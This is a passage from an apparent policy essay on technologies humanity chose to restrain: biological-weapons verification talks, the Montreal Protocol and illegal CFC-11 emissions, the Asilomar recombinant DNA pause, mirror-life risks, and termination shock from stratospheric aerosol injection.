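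A continuing American programme might have held the Soviets back, if they saw the American exit as a chance to gain a monopoly. But it might instead have given Soviet biologists an even better case for more money. The second seems more likely, given how often each side in the Cold War used the other's work to justify its own, but this is a guess.

Defenders of Nixon's decision are right that the United States didn't need the weapons it gave up. There is no known occasion during the twenty years or so of Soviet cheating when an American germ arsenal would have helped. But the cheating was still dangerous. The 66 people known to have died at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens, but an escaped contagious engineered virus could have killed people in every country. American restraint removed only the American share of the risk, and the Soviet share could have been reduced only with some way of checking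 Soviet compliance.

Most other countries did stay out. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared. But South Africa ran a small secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins before the 1991 Gulf War. The weapons' own drawbacks may also explain some of the restraint, since many governments would have had little use for them anyway. Still, no government today openly claims to have biological weapons or a right to build them, so a military that wants them has to pursue them in secret.

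### Why nobody can check compliance yet

Inspecting for biological weapons is harder than inspecting for nuclear ones. The same steel tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Counting stocks is of little use because a few cells can grow into a large supply within days, and a factory can clean its equipment before inspectors arrive. Even so, inspectors with enough time and power can find a large programme. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported tonnes more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Checking imports in this way would probably miss a small laboratory.

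In 1995 the BWC's members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. Under the 2001 draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept short visits to some of them, and allow an investigation if another member made a serious accusation. A new international organisation would run the system.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures wouldn't catch a determined cheat but could expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks collapsed. The American objection was partly right, because a few announced visits a year wouldn't have uncovered a well-hidden laboratory. But a programme the size of Biopreparat would have had to leave dozens of sites out of its declarations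 or disguise them for visitors, and a defector could have exposed the lie at any time. If large programmes are the most dangerous, a system that catches only those is still worth having.

American defensive work was also hard to tell from a violation. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how it worked. The government considered this defensive, but some experts said the treaty bans building such devices for any reason. Washington would surely have been suspicious if a rival had secretly done the same.

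The members didn't seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, recorded that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. The talks continued into 2026.

By February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should create a separate group on compliance and verification. Delegates disagreed about what the group should discuss. The United States wanted to limit it to the ban itself and the duty to destroy or convert existing stocks. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share biological technology for peaceful purposes. Delegates also disagreed about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations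 said that no verification system could work without legal force. The United States questioned the wording again in August.

Russia and Iran had raised most of the objections in the preceding sessions, but they weren't the only obstacle at the August session, where delegates from several countries refused to confirm text they had already accepted informally. By the end of the week, delegates had still agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, including nearly all the passages on what the verification talks could cover. Export controls remained among the hardest subjects, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, and others want to keep the right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

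That left five days of negotiation, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening meeting that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to acquire the means to develop biological weapons, while the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". A deal would only recommend that the 2027 conference set up a group to discuss how verification might work. Negotiators had a full draft on that question in 2001.

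## Ozone-destroying chemicals: a profitable technology the whole world agreed to abandon

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that don't burn, aren't poisonous in normal use and are cheap to make. From the 1930s, manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and later used them to clean electronics. CFCs also destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has now joined, limited CFCs and later banned them. Both the Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention have been violated in secret, but scientists found the largest violation of the Protocol by sampling the air.

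### How CFCs destroy ozone, and why the damage comes late

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years, air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). The new compound then meets a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to start again:

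Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

The loss is much faster over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that reactions with the cloud particles let the chlorine destroy ozone. When sunlight returns in spring, much of the ozone disappears within weeks, leaving the ozone hole.

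CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere. Suppose a factory releases 100 tonnes a year of a gas, and one-fiftieth of the gas in the air breaks down each year. After 20 years the air holds about 1,650 tonnes, of which only about 33 break down each year. If the factory halves its emissions to 50 tonnes a year, the amount in the air keeps growing. It starts to shrink only when emissions have fallen by more than two-thirds, and even if they stop completely, half the gas is still there 35 years later. The real decline has also been slow. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*, chlorine peaked in 1993 and had fallen by only 11.5% when scientists assessed it in 2022.

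CFCs therefore remain a state risk long after the exit. In the stopping rule, every year of delay raises p_e, the risk that remains after leaving, because gas released before the exit continues to do damage. If a society waits for visible harm before it acts, the harm will continue for decades afterward.

In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that the damage could also have come much sooner. Nobody had considered the ozone layer when choosing chlorine, and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. If industry had happened to build its products on bromine compounds instead, there might have been an ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s.

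### From a theory to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory in 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, which accounted for about half of the country's CFC use, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. Canada and some Nordic countries did much the same. Each country acted on its own, which was easy because pumps, roll-ons and other gases worked well enough. But growth in other uses of CFCs had roughly offset these cuts by the mid-1980s.

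The chemical industry argued that governments shouldn't ban a useful product because of an untested theory. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. For a while, the evidence seemed to be shifting in the industry's favor. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but it lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

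In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out the reactions on cloud particles. Ten years of refining the calculations had made people more confident in their predictions without making the predictions more accurate. NASA's satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

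Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. The decisive measurements became public two weeks later. Aircraft flying into the hole had found high levels of chlorine monoxide where the ozone was missing. The treaty's first targets were modest. Industrial countries would freeze their use of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, cut it by 20% in the early 1990s and halve it by the end of the decade. Developing countries had ten more years. Halving emissions would not have stopped chlorine from building up.

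The treaty required members to review the targets regularly, and they soon tightened them. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had to stop by 2010. In five years, members had gone from limiting production to agreeing to end it, mainly because the science had become clearer and substitutes were arriving faster than expected.

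DuPont's interests had changed too. It had largely shelved its research on substitutes around 1980, since they would be more expensive than CFCs and nobody would buy them without a ban. The industry used the lack of substitutes as an argument against regulation, even though it was partly a result of the lack of regulation. By 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. It preferred a treaty to another American ban, because a treaty would also bind its European competitors. In early March 1988 its chairman still told three senators that the evidence didn't justify stopping production. Later that month, after a scientific panel had found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop.

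### Why countries did better by joining

A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is released, as the OECD points out. Every country therefore benefits when another gives up CFCs, and each is tempted to leave that to the others. No world government can force a country to join a treaty or comply with it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better inside it than outside.

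In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) proved in a simple model that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, where "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. He considers the Montreal Protocol's most important device to be its ban on trade between members and non-members in CFCs and some products that contain them.

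Suppose, for illustration, that ten identical countries must each decide whether to give up CFCs. A country that gives them up loses 3, but every country, including that one, gains 1. If all ten give them up, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. If only nine do, the country that keeps using them gets 9. Whatever the others do, each country does better by 2 if it keeps using CFCs, but if they all keep using them, each gets 0.

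Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that each country loses half a unit for every country it can't trade with.

| Other countries in the treaty | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

With the trade ban, a country does better by joining once seven others are in. Until then it does worse, because joining cuts it off from most of its markets. A minimum number of ratifications solves this. If the treaty takes effect only when eight of the ten countries have ratified it, a country loses nothing by ratifying early, and once it takes effect, members do better than outsiders. The minimum wouldn't be enough without the ban, since the last two countries would still gain by staying out. The real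 treaty needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC use in 1986, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

Poorer countries also needed to be paid to join, and the threat of a trade ban makes such payments affordable. Suppose one of the ten countries would lose 6 by giving up CFCs, instead of 3. If the other nine have joined, it gets 4 by joining and 4.5 by staying out, so any payment above 0.5 is enough to bring it in. Without the trade ban, it would get 9 by staying out, and the payment would have to be more than 5.

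India was planning to produce more CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol, but it signed in 1992, after members had promised to help pay for replacing CFCs and its potential export market had shrunk, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The payments come from the Multilateral Fund, which members set up in 1990 and still use for newer chemicals. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, about half of it left over from earlier years.

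A trade ban works only if countries believe that members will carry it out. This one was believable because it covered few goods and benefited the members' own producers, who lost some foreign competitors. It also prevented leakage, the movement of CFC production to countries outside the treaty, according to lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on Barrett's later work. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) is more doubtful about using trade bans against greenhouse gases, because restrictions strong enough to matter might not be credible or legitimate. Almost all traded goods take energy to make, so a similar ban would hurt the countries imposing it far more.

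It is hard to tell how much of the treaty's success came from the ban. Members rarely had to use it, which may mean that the threat worked or that it wasn't needed. Some countries had enough reason to act without it. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if the United States had acted alone, the estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion. The table therefore overstates how tempting it was for rich countries to stay out. The ban and the payments probably mattered most for countries like India, where ultraviolet light was less of a threat and cheap refrigerators would bring greater benefits.

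### The factories that broke the ban

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11. The gas continued to leak from old foam and refrigerators, but these emissions should have fallen steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual worldwide emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and suspected new production somewhere in eastern Asia.

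Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma record a spike whenever polluted air passes over. The CFC-11 spikes had grown since 2012, while stations outside Asia recorded nothing unusual. The team used weather data to simulate how the wind had carried the gas and work out where it had come from. As some of the scientists explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, most of the region's increase came from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts at 40%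 to 60% of the global rise.

The air samples couldn't show who was responsible. But journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers using the banned gas, and the Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), by many of the same scientists, estimated that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, no more than before the rise. Global emissions also fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

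The cheating lasted about six years, which could have been disastrous with germ weapons or a hydrogen bomb. It did little harm with CFCs because a few years of extra emissions are small compared with what had built up over half a century, so there was enough time for slow, imperfect monitoring to work.

The success also depended on the illegal factories being upwind of a monitoring station. Otherwise, scientists would have seen the worldwide rise without knowing where it came from. Nobody has traced the rest of the global increase to a particular place, partly because the stations cover only some regions. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because there is more of it in the air than countries' reported emissions would account for.

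### When the ozone layer should recover

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Scientists have since published the summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The new assessment also covers how deliberately cooling the planet with aerosols would affect ozone.

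The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, but NOAA and NASA attribute this to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. They estimate that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000.

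An exemption in the treaty may cause more delay than the Chinese factories did. Companies can still make ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, on the assumption that hardly any will escape. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of production escapes, not the 0.5% assumed in earlier projections, and that feedstock use is growing. Continued leaks at that rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks in 2025.

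### Why CFCs were easier to give up

A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter, so its change of mind in 1988 had far more effect than Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos. These companies were also well placed to make the replacements, so they could give up CFCs and stay in business. A ban created a market for the replacements, which nobody would otherwise have paid extra for.

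B, the benefit given up by leaving, also stayed small because there were substitutes. People wanted refrigerators and antiperspirant sprays that worked, and didn't care which gas was in them. Some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water, or skip the cleaning. Progress has been slower where there was no good substitute. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that aircraft still carry halon 1301, a bromine compound, to put out fires. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut those too.

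CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, though a government that kept making them while others stopped might sell some cheap refrigerators. Governments therefore didn't have the fear that drove Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, that coming second would be a disaster. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating could safely wait for another year of air samples.

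## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: scientists who paused their own research

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, and some of the eleven were postponing their own work. The pause lasted seven months and ended with rules for resuming the experiments. Fifty years later, another group of biologists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror-image bacteria, asked that nobody create them at all.

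### The experiment that Berg put off

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg's student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. If the bacteria escaped, they might carry tumour-virus genes from person to person. Several million people had already received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine without any sign of extra cancers, but nobody had looked thoroughly. Berg consulted other scientists, and that autumn he shelved the plan to put the hybrid into *E. coli*.

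Berg's restraint hardly changed the risk by itself. Within two years other researchers had found a much easier way to join DNA, and some of them wrote asking for the materials to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described the new method, which he had helped invent, at a conference in New Hampshire. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy gave the job to Berg.

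### What the 1974 letter asked for

Berg's committee published its answer in *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), its members asked scientists to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other hosts

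They asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" plans to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

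Many scientists disliked the request, but Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied with it. Their claim can only cover open research, since outsiders could not see into the secret Soviet weapons laboratories.

Conditions favoured the pause among scientists who published their work. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Boyer and his partner Stanley Cohen, who had the most to gain from carrying on, both signed the letter. The NIH paid for most of the American research and some of the European, so anyone who ignored the letter would eventually have had to explain it to a funder. The signers had also asked for very little. Most of biology could continue, a meeting to discuss how to resume was only months away, and scientists who waited would not fall behind as long as their rivals waited too. In the stopping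 rule, B and K were both close to zero.

### Graded precautions at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They wouldn't have learned much from a longer pause because, as Fredrickson points out, the experiments they had deferred were the ones that could show whether the danger was real.

The scientists chose to match their precautions to the estimated danger and revise both as they learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

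| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be very small. | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it is no more harmful or harder to treat. | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
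| Moderate | The work might produce a significant cause of disease or ecological damage. | Gloves, low air pressure so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | The work might do severe harm. | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The most important idea was to use weakened bacteria, which Sydney Brenner of Cambridge championed. Suppose a culture escapes from one experiment in a thousand, and escaped bacteria of a weakened strain establish themselves one time in a million. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is one in a billion. Scientists would first have to create and test the strains, but they now had a way to make the experiments safer instead of just delaying them.

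Some experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from the most dangerous germs, with toxin genes, and with large batches that might make harmful products. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over". Only four or five opposed the final statement, but two of them, James Watson and Cohen, had signed the letter that began the pause. Watson now thought the proposed restrictions went too far. Cohen objected that he couldn't vote for wording he hadn't seen.

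### How the rules tightened and then loosened

An NIH committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies that supported recombinant DNA research adopted them, and that most industries chose to comply.

Donald Fredrickson, the historian of Asilomar quoted above, was also the NIH director who issued the guidelines. By then, he writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". He had reason to emphasise this, since he was defending his decision to publish the guidelines before completing an environmental review. Still, it is plausible that goodwill could support a pause of several months but not several years.

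The guidelines needed revision within six months, but the NIH took two and a half years to finish it. By then the public had become involved. Cities held hearings, and members of Congress introduced a dozen bills. Opponents filed one lawsuit to stop all recombinant DNA research and another to stop a study that would have measured the risk.

In 1977 experts on infection concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. Biologists also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. Looser rules took effect in January 1979 and exempted many experiments. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. They add that most of the work was unregulated by then, and that pupils were doing some of it in good high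 schools.

### Who was missing from the room

Berg chose the meeting's participants himself, mostly from among leading molecular biologists. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists couldn't regulate their own field wisely and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg replies that more than a tenth of those present were journalists and that their reports won the public's trust. But the journalists couldn't vote, and they had agreed not to publish anything until the meeting ended. The NIH held its first public hearing a year later, when a draft of the rules already existed.

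The narrow guest list also weakened the science. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the panel on bacteria which of its members had handled germs that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. Fredrickson later agreed more experts on infection should have helped write the rules, since they better understood how unlikely an epidemic was. Here the scientists' control of the process made them too cautious, which is not what their critics had feared.

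The meeting also didn't cover weapons. Berg's defence is that three days were barely enough to discuss the risk of accidents, and that other uses were still far off. That is a reasonable defence for leaving out genetically modified crops, which critics said he should have discussed too. It is weaker for weapons, because airlocks and weakened bacteria protect against accidents but not against a scientist who intends harm. The participants couldn't have known about the Soviet weapons programme, though, and at the end of the meeting a Soviet delegate told them that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

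### Was the pause a mistake?

The pause was a good decision, because nobody knew in 1974 that the scientists who said there was no danger would turn out to be right. Suppose the deferred experiments had a 1% chance of causing an outbreak, an outbreak would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and a seven-month delay would mean a loss of 1. If the delay was long enough to find safer methods, it avoided an expected loss of 10, although there was a 99% chance that it would later look like a waste of time.

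Fredrickson argues that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore both the absence of accidents and the later discoveries. That seems right for the pause, but the rules that followed are easier to criticise because they stayed in force after the evidence had changed. The signers had asked for a few months' delay and got several years of hearings, lawsuits and paperwork, so K was larger than they expected. In a 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations, a history of science magazine, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time, but he wasn't sure he would make the same choice again.

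### Why mirror bacteria might be so dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all such molecules reversed. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

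Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right-hand glove. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut up, a step that normally helps the body recognise an invader, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Much ordinary food is also handed, so mirror bacteria would have trouble using it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, judge that these are plentiful enough for mirror bacteria to grow in many places, including inside other living things.

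Those 38 scientists published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that they couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to build mirror life was at least ten years away. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, so the case rests on inference from experiments with single molecules. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, points out in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that we don't know whether such organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside a laboratory.

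In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had already awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, for research aimed at designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Some of the 38 had shared this goal. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they weren't extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

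The mirror-life scientists considered Asilomar's solution and rejected it. A mirror bacterium could be made to depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, and once it existed, somebody else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients but couldn't protect whole ecosystems. The benefits would be small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. With a small benefit (B) and an enormous loss (L), the stopping rule favours quitting even if the chance of disaster is very low.

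### The debate since the warning

In February 2025, after another meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester have also held meetings or talks on the subject, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

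Broad agreement matters more for mirror life than it did for CFCs, because one laboratory could be enough to release a mirror bacterium, whereas a few illegal CFC factories did little lasting damage. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who signed the warning, told the AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

Larger institutions then took up the question. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing (Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, advises the American government to start now on slow measures such as laws and treaties, and not to rely on countermeasures. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could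 End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, which could help enforce a ban but might be of little use after a release.

One of the experts Cara interviewed was "terrified" of mirror life, while another took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making it. The second expert may be right about the timing, but that isn't an argument against a ban. If the technology is decades away, we would lose little by giving it up now. Robinson's doubt about how the organisms would behave is a better objection, and a reason to do more research on mirror molecules before anyone treats the worst case as likely.

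### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone defends building a mirror bacterium, so the harder argument is about the research that leads up to it. Some researchers study mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because they tend to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions. Others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch to learn how life works. Neither group is trying to make mirror life, but progress in both fields would make it easier. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on these questions. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit allied with the scientists behind the warning, requested the workshop. Late in 2025, the fund warned that research with other aims might accidentally open the way to mirror life.

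Adamala and colleagues would forbid making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a cell, and would place no new limits on making individual mirror molecules. Such a late limit protects nearly all the useful work, but anyone willing to break it could have little research left to do. Suppose a mirror bacterium would take 20 years of research. If everyone else stops after 18, a secret project needs only two more years, and other countries have little time to notice it. Stopping after ten would give them much longer to respond, but patients may lose some good drugs. The two scientists in Think Global Health concede that it is unclear what rules should cover the work between individual molecules and a complete genome or protein set, or how anyone would enforce them.

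The line will probably become harder to move over time. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Korzekwa finds that scientists have unusual influence over a technology early on, when its field is small and a few respected people can change its norms. He doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where many people have already built careers. Mirror life has no factories, no customers and, as far as anyone knows, no researchers still trying to create it. If companies come to depend on a mirror component for their drugs, they will have a reason to oppose restricting it.

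Stopping this early also risks losing benefits that few people foresee. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications either, and Berg and Singer write that very few people at Asilomar foresaw how much would come of it. A permanent ban would have prevented the experiments that showed it was safe, and patients would have gone without the hormones and vaccines that companies later made with it. This objection applies less strongly to mirror bacteria, because the proposed ban would not cover mirror molecules, which account for most of the expected benefits. Researchers can also use those molecules to study how immune systems would respond to mirror bacteria, without building anything that can reproduce.

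## Cooling the planet with aerosols: when stopping suddenly is itself the danger

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposed way to cool the Earth. Aircraft would spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, where they would send a little sunlight back to space. Volcanoes do this naturally, and the Earth cooled for a while after Mount Pinatubo threw sulphur compounds into the stratosphere in 1991. Aerosol injection would be easy to abandon today, but after decades of use a sudden stop could do more damage than carrying on. Nobody has tried it deliberately on a scale that would change the climate, so the evidence about stopping comes almost entirely from computer models.

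### Why the hidden warming comes back quickly

The particles would mask the warming caused by greenhouse gases without removing the gases. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped for good, the temperature would climb rapidly towards the level it would have reached without them. Researchers call this termination shock.

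Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, compared 11 climate models. In each one, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year for 50 years while the modellers dimmed the sun to cancel the warming. They then restored full sunlight at once. By that time the dimming was hiding about 1.2 °C. The hidden warming fell to 37% of its size in 6.3 years on average, so the warming that has returned after t years is roughly:

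masked warming × (1 − e^(−t/6.3))

If the particles were masking 1 °C of warming, about 0.55 °C would return in five years and 0.8 °C in ten. The ten-year figure ranges from about 0.7 to 0.9 °C across the typical spread of the models. New greenhouse warming of 0.2 °C a decade would bring the ten-year total to about 1 °C, compared with 0.2 °C without the rebound. The real rebound would start a little later than in the models, because particles thin out gradually.

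Jones and colleagues found that warming in the first decade after the stop was 4.1 times as fast as in the same models with rising carbon dioxide alone. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites a much higher figure, up to 20 times present-day rates, from a 2007 study by Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira. Both ratios depend on how much warming the particles were offsetting and on the rate used for comparison, so neither is a forecast.

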